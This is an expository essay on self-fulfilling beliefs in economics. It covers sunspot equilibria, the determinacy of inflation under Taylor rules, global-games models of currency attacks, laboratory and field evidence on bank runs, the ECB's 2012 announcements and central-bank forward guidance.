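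Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, found that such signals, or sunspots, cannot affect fully rational people who agree on the odds and can all insure against sunspots in a complete set of competitive markets. A sunspot does not change the total amount of goods, so anyone who would lose from it can buy insurance from someone who would gain. People who dislike risk will do so until the sunspot makes no difference to anyone. Sunspots can matter if some people cannot take part in the insurance market, for example because they are born after the sunspot appears. Sunspots are certain to matter if people disagree about the odds, because people will bet on them.

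Costas Azariadis reached similar results in 1981 in a more conventional macroeconomic model. According to Shell, sunspots can drive fluctuations indefinitely in that model. Cass and Shell showed that sunspots can also create outcomes that would otherwise be impossible, by constructing an economy that has only one equilibrium when people ignore sunspots and at least one more when they pay attention to them. James Duffy and Eric Fisher (2005) produced sunspot effects in laboratory markets.

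The same event can be both a sunspot and news. A gloomy official report may contain some real information about a bank's loans and also convince depositors that others will run. Shell argues that if solar activity has only a tiny effect on crops but a large one on the economy, most of its influence must come from people using it as a signal.

Sunspots also qualify Muth's view that a published forecast moves a rational public only if it contains new information. When there are several equilibria, a forecast with no new information can still move the economy by giving people a reason to expect the same thing. But the forecast has to reach nearly everyone. Diamond notes that a few worried depositors are not enough to start a run, since each patient depositor would need to expect more than 72 withdrawals. A newspaper story that a bank is in trouble could start a run even if many readers knew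 it was false, because they might expect other readers to act on it.

### Many correct paths for inflation

People who forecast inflation have to forecast a whole path, and many paths can come true even if every response is a straight line. Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, shows this with a model of two equations:

- interest rate = r + expected inflation next year
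- interest rate = r + φ × inflation this year

In the first equation, lenders require a fixed real return r on top of the inflation they expect. The second is the central bank's rule, called a Taylor rule after the economist John Taylor. The inflation target is zero to keep the arithmetic simple, and φ (phi) measures how strongly the bank responds to inflation. Since both equations give the same interest rate,

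expected inflation next year = φ × inflation this year

Suppose φ is 0.5. If inflation is 4 percent this year, people must expect 2 percent next year, then 1 percent, then 0.5 percent. If it is 8 percent instead, they must expect 4 percent, then 2 percent. Any starting point gives a path that fades towards zero and comes true if people expect it. Economists call this indeterminacy because the model does not determine a single path for the economy.

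Sunspots can also affect each of these paths. The equation determines only expected inflation, so actual inflation can differ from it in response to any signal, as long as the surprises average zero. If inflation is 2 percent this year, expected inflation for next year is 1 percent. Next year's inflation could then be 2 percent if a coin lands heads and zero if it lands tails, without anyone having made an avoidable mistake.

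If φ is 1.5, inflation of 1 percent this year requires people to expect 1.5 percent next year, 2.25 percent the year after, and almost 58 percent in ten years. If inflation starts below zero, deflation gets ever faster, at least while interest rates are free to fall. Inflation stays bounded only if it starts at zero and remains there. A sunspot that moved inflation even slightly would put it on an explosive path, so if people rule out explosive paths, they also rule out sunspots. The Taylor principle is the advice that a central bank should raise its interest rate by more than one point for each point of inflation.

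Central bankers usually defend this advice by arguing that a higher real interest rate reduces spending and so lowers inflation. That cannot happen in Cochrane's model, where the real rate is fixed and a higher interest rate always goes with higher expected inflation. The Taylor principle works there by making every path but one explode. A value of φ below −1 would also leave only one bounded path, because on all the others inflation and deflation would alternate in ever larger swings. Cochrane finds that determinacy depends on the same logic in the standard model that central banks build on, where prices adjust slowly and the bank can change the real rate.

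### Does anything rule out the explosive paths?

Cochrane objects that no economic force rules out the paths on which inflation explodes. Households will not let their real wealth grow forever without spending it, which rules out some paths on which real quantities explode. But if all money amounts rise together, nobody has to hold more real wealth than they want. Hyperinflations have also happened. On this view, a value of φ above 1 leaves as many equilibria as a value below 1, and economists have simply agreed to discard all but one.

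Some of the discarded paths do not explode. Interest rates cannot fall far below zero, because people would hold cash instead. Suppose that r is 2 percent, φ is 1.5 and inflation starts at −1 percent. The bank sets a rate of 0.5 percent, so people expect inflation of −1.5 percent next year. The bank then cuts the rate to zero, and inflation settles at −2 percent.

Cochrane quotes two replies based on what people could reasonably expect. Michael Woodford argues that the economy can leave the target path only if expectations about the distant future change a lot, which seems unlikely. Robert King suggests that announcing the rule may be enough to convince people that inflation will stay on target. Cochrane answers that people living in this model, with a central bank committed to the rule whatever happened, would have good reason to expect hyperinflation. He adds that anyone who finds that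 expectation absurd does not believe the model describes our world.

Other economists add an emergency policy. Woodford, for example, suggests the government could promise to tie the currency to a commodity if inflation got out of control. But a promise to end a hyperinflation does not prevent one from starting, because people can correctly expect inflation to rise until the government steps in. Cochrane finds that these proposals rule out the path only by assuming two incompatible policies. For example, the government stops all inflation, which requires an interest rate of r, while the central bank still sets the enormous rate that its rule prescribes. Angeletos and Lian (2022), in *Determinacy without the Taylor Principle*, read this literature more favourably and think more sophisticated policies can avoid such threats.

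In *Inflation Determination with Taylor Rules*, a reply to an earlier version of Cochrane's paper, McCallum (2008) concedes that the usual logic does not exclude explosive inflation, but argues that an equilibrium is plausible only if people could learn it from data. In the two-equation model, this year's inflation equals expected inflation divided by φ, so its response to expectations has a slope of 1/φ. When φ is above 1, the slope is below 1, and the target path passes the previous section's test of stability under learning. The explosive paths fail the test because people who kept re-estimating how inflation behaves could not converge on one of them.

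This seems the best reply, because it gives a reason for choosing the target path that doesn't depend on a threat people wouldn't believe. Cochrane's main point still holds, though, since the reason comes from an added theory of learning, not from rational expectations. The results also depend on details. Angeletos and Lian note that sunspot paths can be learnable if the bank responds to expected rather than actual inflation, and that economists dispute how far the results on other paths depend on which shocks people can observe.

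Cochrane prefers the theory that fiscal policy determines the price level. Suppose that government debt with a face value of 100 falls due, and that future budget surpluses are worth 50 baskets of goods. If the government will not change its taxes or spending to suit the price level, a basket must cost 2, because that is the only price at which the debt is worth 50 baskets. The Taylor-rule account assumes instead that the government raises or cuts taxes to fit the price level. Angeletos and Lian judge the two theories equally coherent, and hard to test because they differ over what governments and central banks would do on paths that never occur.

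### How a little uncertainty can leave one equilibrium

Morris and Shin challenged multiplicity more directly, arguing that it comes from assuming that all speculators know the state of the economy exactly and know that everyone else does too. In their model, each speculator gets a private reading of θ with a small error. For the currency in the earlier example, we can assume that each reading is off by up to 1 point in either direction.

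A speculator with a reading of 18 knows that θ is below 20 and that the government will give up, so selling is profitable whatever others do. A reading of 20.5 means that θ lies between 19.5 and 21.5, with a one in four chance of being below 20. If θ is below 20, the speculator gains about 80 cents from selling, so selling brings in about 20 cents on average even if no one with a higher reading joins in. That is more than the 10-cent cost, so everyone with a reading up to 20.5 sells.

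Other speculators can work this out. If θ is below 20.5, at least half of the speculators get readings below 20.5 and sell, so the government gives up. A speculator with a reading of 21 sees a one in four chance that θ is below 20.5 and should also sell. That changes the calculation for a reading of 21.5, and so on upwards. The steps get smaller as the currency gets stronger, because there is less to gain from its fall.

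Similar reasoning works from the top down. Speculators with readings above 90 do not sell, because they expect to gain less than 10 cents even if the attack succeeds. Someone with a reading just below 90 knows this and sees about an even chance that θ is above 90. If it is, most speculators will not sell and the attack will fail. An expected gain of about 5 cents does not cover the cost, so this speculator does not sell either, and nor does anyone with a slightly lower reading.

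The two lines of reasoning converge on a reading of about 80. A speculator with that reading thinks θ is as likely to be below it as above it. The attack succeeds if θ is below, because more than half of the others then have readings under 80, and fails if θ is above. An even chance of gaining 20 cents is worth exactly the 10 cents it costs. With very small errors, speculators attack if θ is below 80 and hold back if it is above, so each strength of the economy now has one outcome and one correct forecast.

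Beliefs about others still matter in this result. Speculators attack a currency that could survive because they worry about what others believe about one another. If θ is 70, the government would keep the currency at 100 if nobody attacked, and every speculator knows this. Everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and this chain continues for 25 steps but fails at the next one. The upward reasoning starts because the chain does not continue forever.

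A single equilibrium also lets economists predict a policy's effects. If a tax raised the cost of an attack from 10 cents to 15, the borderline would fall from 80 to 70. If sales by only a quarter of speculators could force the government to give up, an attack at the borderline would have a three in four chance of success, and the borderline would rise from 80 to about 87. Morris and Shin's formula puts the chance at one half in every case, a mistake that Frank Heinemann corrected in 2000, but the uniqueness result has held up well. In *Speculative attacks*, Heinemann and Illing extended it to more kinds of error and found that it survives even if speculators can respond to sunspots.

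Angeletos and Lian apply related reasoning to inflation. When φ is below 1, people respond to an old sunspot only because they expect later generations to respond too. Suppose that a small share of the population's knowledge of past events, say 5 percent, disappears each year. About 8 percent of people then still know of a coin toss after 50 years, and fewer than 1 percent after a century. Eventually too few people know of it for anyone to expect a response, so people have no reason to respond earlier either. Only the equilibrium without sunspots remains, whatever the value of φ. This does not answer Cochrane, because Angeletos and Lian consider only bounded paths. They also warn that indeterminacy could return if markets or other institutions help people to coordinate.

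### What public information does

Morris and Shin's argument depends on speculators relying on their own readings. Suppose a trusted forecaster publishes the exact value of θ. Everyone knows it, knows that everyone else has seen it, and can ignore the private readings. For any value between 20 and 90, an attack and no attack are both equilibria again. An imperfect forecast can have the same effect if speculators give it far more weight than their own readings. A speculator at the borderline then no longer sees the others as spread evenly on both sides. Their opinions all lie close to the published number, and each speculator has to guess how the others will respond to it.

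Morris and Shin recommend prominent public announcements to stop crises that start from doubts about what others believe. They think the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for Mexico worked more because it was so public than because of the money. In their model, though, an announcement can help or harm. If θ is 70, speculators who have only private readings of it are certain to attack the currency, and publishing θ makes it possible that they won't. If θ is 85, speculators with only private readings won't attack, and publishing θ makes an attack possible.

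Public information can also come from a market price instead of a forecaster. In *Crises and Prices* (2006), Angeletos and Werning added a financial market to a model of this kind. Traders act on their private readings, so the price combines those readings into a signal that everyone can see, and more accurate readings make the price more accurate. When the errors in the readings are small enough, multiple equilibria always return. Morris and Shin found the opposite in a model where nobody could learn from a price.

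Angeletos and Werning get similar results when people can watch what others do. Diamond uses the same idea to argue that a bank should have a large lobby or fast tellers, because passers-by who see a queue stretching into the street may conclude that a run has begun.

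## Is there evidence that beliefs alone decide outcomes?

On 26 June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter in which he questioned whether IndyMac, a large American mortgage lender, was viable. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed the next month. Some people blamed the letter, which may have led depositors to expect a run. But house prices were collapsing and IndyMac was in serious trouble, so depositors also had good reason to withdraw regardless of what they expected others to do. Either explanation would produce the same withdrawals, so the withdrawals alone can't be used to tell which is right.

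*Do Sunspots Matter? Evidence from an Experimental Study of Bank Runs* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014) describes how economists usually look for panics. They explain bank failures statistically, using measures of each bank's condition and of the economy, and treat a large unexplained remainder as a sign of panic. Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason did this for the Great Depression. Their measures accounted well for the risk of failure in three crises in 1930 and 1931, but in early 1933 the risk rose much further than the measures could explain.

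This method can overstate panic, because the remainder includes anything that depositors knew and the statistician did not measure. It can also understate panic, because depositors have most reason to fear each other's withdrawals when a bank is weak. In the currency example from the previous section, speculators with slightly inaccurate private readings attack whenever the currency's strength is below 80. A statistician who measured that strength would predict every attack and find no remainder to attribute to panic. Yet any currency with a strength between 20 and 80 would have survived if speculators had not expected each other to sell.

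The economist Itay Goldstein argued that the ideal evidence would show people changing their choices because of what they believe others will do. Ordinary data rarely show this, so much of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Random announcements in the laboratory

Experimenters can make an announcement at random and tell everyone that it is random. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, did this in a market with five buyers and five sellers. The goods were worth more to buyers and cost sellers more if the market price reached 150 than if it stayed below. Traders would therefore be right if they all expected a high price, and also if they all expected a low one. Before each trading period, the experimenters tossed a coin in public to decide whether to announce a high or a low forecast.

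When traders submitted sealed bids and offers and a single price cleared the market, the price followed the coin every time. When they could watch each other's bids and offers arrive, it followed the coin only sometimes. Duffy and Fisher attribute this to traders trying to push the price towards the level that paid them more. When the experimenters announced "sunshine" or "rain" instead of a high or low forecast, traders no longer coordinated on the announcement, even with sealed bids.

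Duffy and Fisher had trained their traders to connect the announcements with prices, so the traders may have been following a habit they had just learned. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer left out the training in *The power of sunspots* (2019). They had 288 students in Berlin play a simpler game for 80 rounds, in groups of six. In each round the computer paired the students at random, and each chose a number from 0 to 100. If both players in a pair chose the same number, whatever it was, each earned 200 points. Otherwise each lost part of the 200, equal to the square of the difference divided by 50, so they lost 50 points if their numbers were 50 apart and all 200 if they were 100 apart. The safe choice was 50, because a player who chose it could not lose more than 50 points.

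In most versions of the game, players also saw signals of 0 or 100, which they knew had no effect on their earnings.

| Signals | Groups | Average distance of choices from 50 | Where groups settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.8 | All on 50 |
| Private, the same for both players 62.5% of the time | 6 | 2.5 | All on 50 |
| Private, the same for both players 90.5% of the time | 6 | 17.3 | Three on 50, two on 10 or 90 depending on the signal, one on nothing |
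| One public signal | 6 | 46.7 | All on the signal |
| One public signal and one private signal each | 12 | 31.6 | Five on the public signal, two on 25 or 75 depending on it, one on 50, four on nothing |

A public signal was thus enough to draw every group away from the safe choice without any training. In theory, private signals should have had no effect. A player who expects a partner to follow a private signal does best to hedge by moving towards 50. The partner should then move further still, and so on until both choose 50. But when the two signals nearly always matched, hedging gained a player little. Fehr and colleagues calculated that two players who followed their signals earned 181 points on average, while the best reply to such a partner earned 183. Participants in the positive feedback markets described earlier also had little reason to correct a shared mistake.

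Private signals also weakened the effect of the public one. Partners chose the same or neighbouring numbers 83 percent of the time when they had only a public signal, and 55 percent when each also had a private one. Two public signals did not disrupt coordination in this way, because groups quickly learned to choose the average of the two. Fehr and colleagues suggest that a central bank's announcement may likewise have less influence when private forecasts compete with it.

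But nobody in their game had a reason to resist the signal, because every number paid equally well if both players chose it, whereas a bank run leaves everyone worse off. *Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2018) used a model economy in which one steady state paid more than another. Some groups still followed random announcements, while others appeared to settle on the higher-paying or the lower-paying state.

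### Random forecasts of bank runs

*Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2019) tested whether random forecasts could cause bank runs. Ten participants each had a deposit of 1 in an experimental bank. If all of them waited, they got 2 each, and if all withdrew, they got 1 each. The experimenters varied the payment for early withdrawal. Depending on that payment, 20, 70 or 90 percent of depositors had to wait before waiting paid more than withdrawing.

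In every round, participants saw a forecast that withdrawals would be either above or below the tipping point. The experimenters explained in the instructions that the forecasts were random and that they themselves knew no more than the participants about what would happen. In six practice rounds, the experimenters set the withdrawals so that the forecasts came true. The participants then played 50 rounds for money.

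When only 20 percent had to wait, almost nobody withdrew. Arifovic and Jiang report an average of 0.21 withdrawals after a low forecast and 0.26 after a high one. When 90 percent had to wait, almost everyone withdrew, with averages of 8.09 and 8.78. The forecast had a large effect only in the middle case, where people were unsure what others would do. There it made a difference of about five withdrawals out of ten. Four of the six groups ran after high forecasts and stayed calm after low ones for the whole session. The other two followed the forecasts for 20 rounds or more and then settled on a permanent run.

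This suggests that a forecast has most influence when people can't easily guess what others will do. Arifovic and Jiang advise officials to choose their words especially carefully in a crisis. But the practice rounds may have taught people to follow the forecasts, and a real bank has far more than ten depositors.

Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of group size in *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*. They linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia, recruited more than 1,200 people, and ran the same game in groups of 10 and groups of 78 to 90. The early payment was either 1.54 or 1.33. For waiting to pay as much as taking the early payment, 70 percent of the group had to wait in the first case and half in the second. The practice rounds again encouraged people to follow the forecasts.

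| Early payment | Size of group | Ended in a run | Ended with everyone waiting | Followed the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1.54 | 78 to 90 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.33 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1.33 | 78 to 90 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Arifovic and colleagues counted a group as having reached one of these outcomes if at least 80 percent of its members played that way in the last ten rounds. No large group ended up following the forecasts, although one followed them for most of the session before settling on a run. Even the small groups support the earlier result less than the table suggests. Six of them came closest to repeating Arifovic and Jiang's middle case, with the same payments and the same tendency for forecasts to persist from round to round, and none of those six ended up following the forecasts. The two small groups that did were in a version where each forecast was independent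 of the last.

The experiment still gives good evidence that beliefs about others matter. Small groups with identical payments reached opposite outcomes, and a depositor's best choice depended on what the others were doing. Differences between individuals may have initially moved some groups toward one outcome or the other, but they had lasting effects because people responded to each other.

Large groups were much more predictable. All eight ran when the early payment was 1.54, and all four waited when it was 1.33. Arifovic and colleagues think that people in a large group are less sure what others will do and therefore choose the safer option. Chance may also explain some of the difference between large and small groups. In one version with the higher payment, 31 percent of people in the large groups withdrew in the first paid round, just above the 30 percent at which withdrawing pays better.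 A group of ten can easily start far below that level by chance, which is very unlikely in a group of 80. If real banks resemble the large groups, an outsider who knows the payments could often predict whether depositors will run, even though each of them runs because of the others.

Depositors also respond to withdrawals at other banks. In *An Experiment on the Causes of Bank Run Contagions*, Chakravarty, Fonseca and Kaplan (2012) set up two banks and let depositors at one see only the withdrawals at the other. More withdrawals at the second bank could start a panic at the first even when the two banks' finances were unrelated, but fewer withdrawals did not calm a panic.

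### A run on life insurers

In the summer of 1999 the rating agency Moody's downgraded General American, an American life insurer, by one notch. The insurer had borrowed about $5 billion from money market funds, which could demand repayment at seven days' notice. Within about two weeks the funds asked for more than $4 billion back, and the state of Missouri soon took over the company. *Self-Fulfilling Runs* (Foley-Fisher, Narajabad and Verani, 2020) studies a similar but larger run that began in 2007, and develops a way to measure how much investors' fear that others would withdraw added to it.

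Life insurers had sold notes that investors could extend or give up only on dates fixed when the notes were issued. An investor who gave up a note was repaid after a further fixed period, usually about a year or less. For example, an investor might have to decide on 1 September and get another chance on 1 October. If none of the insurer's other investors can leave during September, this investor loses nothing by waiting. But if the holders of half the notes can leave during September, an investor who waits may find that many others have already joined the queue for repayment. The dates had often been set years earlier, so they changed how much investors had to fear from each other without changing the insurer's finances.

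Foley-Fisher and colleagues collected the terms of these notes by hand and analysed 1,129 decision dates from 2005 to 2010. For each date, they calculated the share of the insurer's notes that could be withdrawn before the investor's next decision date. They used the position three months earlier so that the run itself would not distort the figure. From this share, they estimated how investors responded to the withdrawals they expected others to make. A rise of 10 percentage points in expected withdrawals led investors to withdraw about 22 percentage points more of a note.

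Investors gave up notes worth $18 billion between mid-2007 and the end of 2008. An early version of the study attributed 41 percent of this, roughly $7 billion, to investors' expectations about each other. The published version gives a figure of at least 40 percent.

To address the most obvious objection, that bad news hit all the insurers at once, Foley-Fisher and colleagues compared decisions made within the same week, when investors had much the same general news. The effect remained. It also remained when they calculated the shares from the notes outstanding on 1 June 2007, before the run started. The insurers could also borrow cheaply from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a government-sponsored group of lenders, so they did not have to sell assets at a loss. Otherwise, investors could have been responding to forced sales that weakened the insurers.

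This is probably the best field evidence that investors run because they expect others to, but it isn't evidence of sunspots. Investors were already worried about American mortgages, and fear that others would withdraw made the resulting withdrawals larger. The study's model can even have a single equilibrium, in which bad prospects lead to a run once investors can withdraw enough of the notes. The 40 percent is therefore an estimate of how much beliefs amplified bad news, and we can't infer from it whether investors could just as well have stayed.

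American banking history also suggests that panics mostly hit weak banks. Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, in *Failing Banks* (2024), studied most American commercial banks from 1865 to 2023. Banks that failed had usually suffered growing losses for years, and simple figures from their published accounts predicted the failures well. This was true even of failures that involved runs, and depositors and other creditors often recovered so little that the bank was probably already insolvent. This evidence makes it unlikely that runs often destroy healthy banks, but it is less informative about weak banks that might have survived without a run.

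### Did sunspots affect American inflation?

In the model from the previous section, inflation can follow many paths if the central bank raises its interest rate by less than one point for each point of inflation. Thomas Lubik and Frank Schorfheide, in *Testing for Indeterminacy* (2004), tested whether this had been true of the United States under the Federal Reserve. They fitted a small model of output, inflation and interest rates to American data from 1960 to 1997, and allowed for both a single path and many. A weak response to inflation with many possible paths fit the data better for the years before Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, while a strong response with a single path fit better after 1982.

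Even if they are right, the result shows that policy permitted sunspots, not that sunspots moved inflation. Lubik and Schorfheide's clearest finding about the earlier period was that the lack of a single path had changed how ordinary shocks spread through the economy.

The test also depends on the details of the model. Suppose inflation fades by half each year, and interest rates rise by half a point for each point of inflation. The two-equation model produces this pattern if the central bank's response φ is 0.5. It also produces this pattern if φ is 1.5 and the bank makes temporary departures from its rule that fade by half each year. To tell the two cases apart, an economist has to assume something about how shocks behave. Andreas Beyer and Roger Farmer made this kind of objection to Lubik and Schorfheide's test in 2007.

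Other economists disputed the finding itself. Athanasios Orphanides used the forecasts the Federal Reserve had at the time, instead of later revised data, and found that it had responded strongly to expected inflation even in the 1970s. He thought its main mistake was overestimating how much the economy could produce. Qazi Haque, Nicolas Groshenny and Mark Weder (2021) added commodity price shocks and slowly adjusting wages to the model, and found that the data before 1979 then favoured a single path. The evidence that sunspots contributed to 1970s inflation is therefore weak.

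### The euro area in 2012

By July 2012 many investors feared that Italy and Spain might default or leave the euro, and Spain had to pay more than 7 percent to borrow for ten years. On 26 July Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that it was ready to do "whatever it takes to preserve the Euro". In September the ECB set out a programme, Outright Monetary Transactions, under which it could buy unlimited amounts of a government's shorter-term bonds if the government accepted the conditions of a European rescue programme. The ECB has never bought a bond this way. Fehr and colleagues cite the speech as an example of the anecdotes on which the case for sunspots outside the laboratory largely rests.

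Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements*, measured how bond yields moved around the speech and the announcements that followed. They estimated that two-year yields fell by about 2 percentage points in Italy and Spain and hardly changed in Germany and France.

Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji argue that the ECB ended a panic. A country with its own currency can always have its central bank create money to repay its debts, but a member of the euro can't, so its lenders have more reason to fear that other lenders will stop lending. De Grauwe and Ji found that in 2010 and 2011 the extra interest that weaker euro members paid rose far more than their debts could explain, and that this didn't happen to countries with similar debts and their own currencies. After the ECB's announcements, the extra interest fell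 most where it had been highest, even though debts were still growing. In Calvo's example from the previous section, a central bank willing to buy the bonds at the price corresponding to a 3 percent interest rate would eliminate the bad equilibrium without having to buy any.

But a promise of support can also be valuable when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose investors see a one in ten chance that a government will default and cost them 40 percent of their money. They will want about 4 percentage points of extra interest. If they come to believe that the ECB would protect them in half of those cases, they will accept about 2. Yields fall by about 2 points, and the ECB buys nothing unless the government gets into trouble. The fact that the ECB never used the programme is therefore compatible with both explanations.

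Arvind Krishnamurthy, Stefan Nagel and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2018) compared bonds in different currencies and from different borrowers to find out why yields fell. They studied this programme together with an earlier one in which the ECB had actually bought bonds. They attributed over a third of the fall to a lower risk of default and about half to the end of market segmentation, in which too few investors had been willing or able to hold these bonds. A large buyer can solve that problem, and expecting one may help too. Less fear that a country would leave the euro accounted for a smaller part of the fall, and they found no sign of that effect in Italy.

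Luigi Bocola and Alessandro Dovis, in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises* (2019), looked for evidence of panic in how Italy borrowed. A government that fears its lenders may suddenly refuse to renew their loans should borrow for longer, so that less debt falls due at once. By contrast, in their model, a government whose finances are simply getting worse has reason to borrow for shorter periods. Italy moved towards shorter borrowing during the crisis, and they estimated that self-fulfilling fears accounted for only 12 percent of the extra interest it paid between 2008 and 2012. They also found that Italian yields fell further after the ECB's announcements than an end to panic could explain, which suggests that investors expected a bailout if things went badly.

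They assume that the Italian treasury chose the maturity of its debt with these risks in mind. If it borrowed for shorter periods mainly because few investors would buy long-term bonds, the share due to panic could be larger than they estimate. De Grauwe and Ji's method can overstate that share, because it counts as panic any bad news that their measures of debt and growth did not capture. The true share probably lies between the two estimates. Even a large share would not make Draghi's speech a sunspot, because investors knew that the ECB could create as many euros as it needed to buy the bonds.

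## Is forward guidance a forecast or a promise?

Draghi's promise concerned bonds that the ECB might have to buy, but central banks more often talk about their own interest rates. In August 2011 the Federal Reserve said that it expected to keep its policy rate exceptionally low until at least mid-2013, and in January 2012 it moved the date to late 2014. Economists call such public statements about the likely or intended path of policy forward guidance. The new date gave American firms a reason to put off investing if they took it as a forecast that the economy would still be weak in 2014, but a reason to invest at once if they took it as a promise of cheap credit even after a recovery.

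### How talk about later rates affects spending now

Woodford points out in *Central-Bank Communication and Policy Effectiveness* (2005) that a change in the overnight interest rate would hardly affect anyone's spending if people expected it to last for one night. Longer loans matter more, and their cost depends on the policy rates that lenders expect. If lenders expect zero for two years and then 2 percent for three, a five-year loan will cost about 1.2 percent plus a margin. If the central bank convinces them it will keep the rate at zero for a third year, the 1.2 percent falls to about 0.8 percent without any change in today's rate.

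Central bankers did not always want to share their plans. Until 1994 the Federal Reserve did not announce its interest rate target after its meetings, so traders had to work it out from the Fed's dealings in the money market. William Poole, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in the 2000s, recalled that many officials had thought policy worked by surprising markets.

Guidance matters most when the policy rate is close to zero, because the bank cannot cut it much further and expectations about later rates are one of the few things it can still change. *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy* (Eggertsson and Woodford, 2003) analysed this problem when Japan's policy rate had been near zero for most of four years. In its model, even large bond purchases have no effect unless they change what people expect of future policy.

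Their analysis uses two equations that economists still use as the basic model of monetary policy. The output gap is the percentage difference between actual output and what the economy would produce if all prices adjusted freely. The natural rate is the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) that would keep this gap at zero.

- output gap now = expected output gap next quarter − σ × (real rate − natural rate)
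- inflation now = κ × output gap now + β × expected inflation next quarter

σ (sigma) measures how much people bring spending forward when the real rate falls, and κ (kappa) measures how much firms raise prices when demand is strong. β (beta) is a number just below 1 that reflects how much firms care about the next quarter. Next quarter's output gap depends in turn on the quarter after it, and so on. If people expect the gap to close in the end, today's gap equals −σ times the sum of all the differences they expect between the real rate and the natural rate, however far ahead.

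### Promising a boom

In Eggertsson and Woodford's main example, the natural rate suddenly falls to −2 percent a year and has a one in ten chance each quarter of returning to its normal 4 percent. A central bank that aims for zero inflation in every quarter cuts its interest rate to zero and will raise it as soon as the natural rate recovers. If prices could not move, output would fall by about 2.5 percent. But weak demand leads firms to cut prices, and once people expect prices to keep falling, the real interest rate rises and demand weakens further. Eggertsson and Woodford calculate that output falls to 14 percent below potential and prices fall by 10 percent a year.

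Permanently raising the inflation target to 2 percent would prevent the slump, because a policy rate of zero would then give a real rate of −2 percent, which is what the economy needs. But inflation would also be 2 percent in good times, which reduces welfare in the model.

The bank can do better with a promise about what it will do after the slump. Suppose the natural rate stays negative for 15 quarters. Under the best policy, the bank keeps its rate at zero for five quarters after the natural rate recovers. This causes a small boom and a little inflation. People who expect the boom spend more during the slump, because they expect cheaper credit and higher incomes, and because expected inflation lowers the real rate. Firms also have less reason to cut prices. The economy then largely avoids the slump and the deflation.

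Eggertsson and Woodford express this promise as a target for the level of prices instead of their rate of growth. In a simplified version, suppose prices fall from 100 to 98 during the slump. A bank with a zero inflation target will try to hold them at 98, while a bank with a price-level target will try to get them back to 100, so people can expect 2 percent of catch-up inflation. The full rule also includes output and raises the target when the bank falls short. Anyone can then use the distance to the target to judge how long the interest rate is likely to stay at zero.

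### Why the bank will want to break its promise

Suppose that a slump will push output 4 percent below potential if people expect normal policy afterwards, but only 2 percent below if they expect a boom with output 1 percent above potential. If the harm in each period is the square of the output gap, normal policy leads to a harm of 16 in the slump and none afterwards. Promising the boom and then allowing it leads to a harm of 4 in the slump and 1 in the boom, or 5 in total.

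Once the economy recovers, however, the bank can no longer affect the slump. Keeping its promise would then do a harm of 1 and raising rates would do none, so if the bank decides afresh, it will raise them. People who foresee this won't expect a boom, so the harm in the slump will be 16 after all.

Economists call this time inconsistency, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott first analysed it in 1977. It can arise even if the bank has good aims and a correct model, and the public understands exactly how the bank behaves. If the bank decides afresh each time, a forecast of low rates after the recovery is not a fixed point, because the bank would raise rates even if everyone believed the forecast. A binding promise would change the bank's response function, and the same forecast would then come true.

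The promise also has to be public. A bank that secretly intended to keep rates low would cause the later inflation without getting any extra spending during the slump. Eggertsson and Woodford add that a central bank can clearly keep its rate low in the future, so people who doubt the promise must doubt that the bank will want to.

### The same sentence as good news and bad news

Campbell, Evans and colleagues gave the two readings of "late 2014" their usual names in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012). Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and the bank's likely policy without committing the bank to anything. Odyssean guidance commits the bank to a course, and is named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Central banks cannot physically bind themselves, so they have to rely on their reputation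 for keeping their word.

Slides for the same project, *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance* (2012), contain a one-line version of the distinction (the FOMC is the committee that sets the Fed's policy rate):

policy rate = usual response to economic conditions + deviations from it

Delphic guidance is a forecast of the usual response, while Odyssean guidance is a promise to deviate from it.

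Suppose people expect both the natural rate and the policy rate to be 2 percent in 2014. The bank announces that its rate will be zero that year, and everyone believes it. For simplicity, prices do not move and σ is 0.5.

If the bank is making a promise, the natural rate will still be 2 percent. A policy rate of zero will then be 2 points too low for a year, and output rises today by 0.5 × 2 = 1 percent. If the bank is making a forecast, it may have learned that the natural rate will be −2 percent. A policy rate of zero will then be 2 points too high, and output falls today by 1 percent.

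People expect the same policy rate whether they take guidance as a forecast or a promise, so a fall in bond yields after an announcement doesn't show how investors have understood it. Forecasts of unemployment and inflation are more informative, and Campbell and colleagues concluded from them that professional forecasters took the Fed's surprises partly as news about the economy. Guidance meant as a forecast, called Delphic guidance, can still help people make better decisions by telling them more about the outlook and the bank's plans, but it is a poor way to end a slump.

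More precise wording does not always settle whether guidance is a forecast or a promise. In December 2012 the Fed replaced its date with thresholds, saying it would keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent and it expected inflation of no more than 2.5 percent. Charles Evans, who co-wrote the paper and was then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, had proposed thresholds of 7 and 3 percent. Thresholds let people check whether the bank is keeping its word, and they limit how much inflation it has to accept. But they are an Odyssean promise only if the Fed would otherwise have raised its rate sooner, which outsiders cannot observe.

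### What central banks publish

Central banks have rarely made explicit promises. Caballero and Simsek (2026), in *Forward Guidance and Financial Conditions*, cite a count by Briggs and colleagues (2026) of guidance by major central banks. About half of these banks used guidance in the early 2000s, and almost all did by the end of the 2010s. But Briggs and colleagues found only four episodes in which a bank explicitly committed to a path for its rate. In all other cases the bank described a likely path without committing to it.

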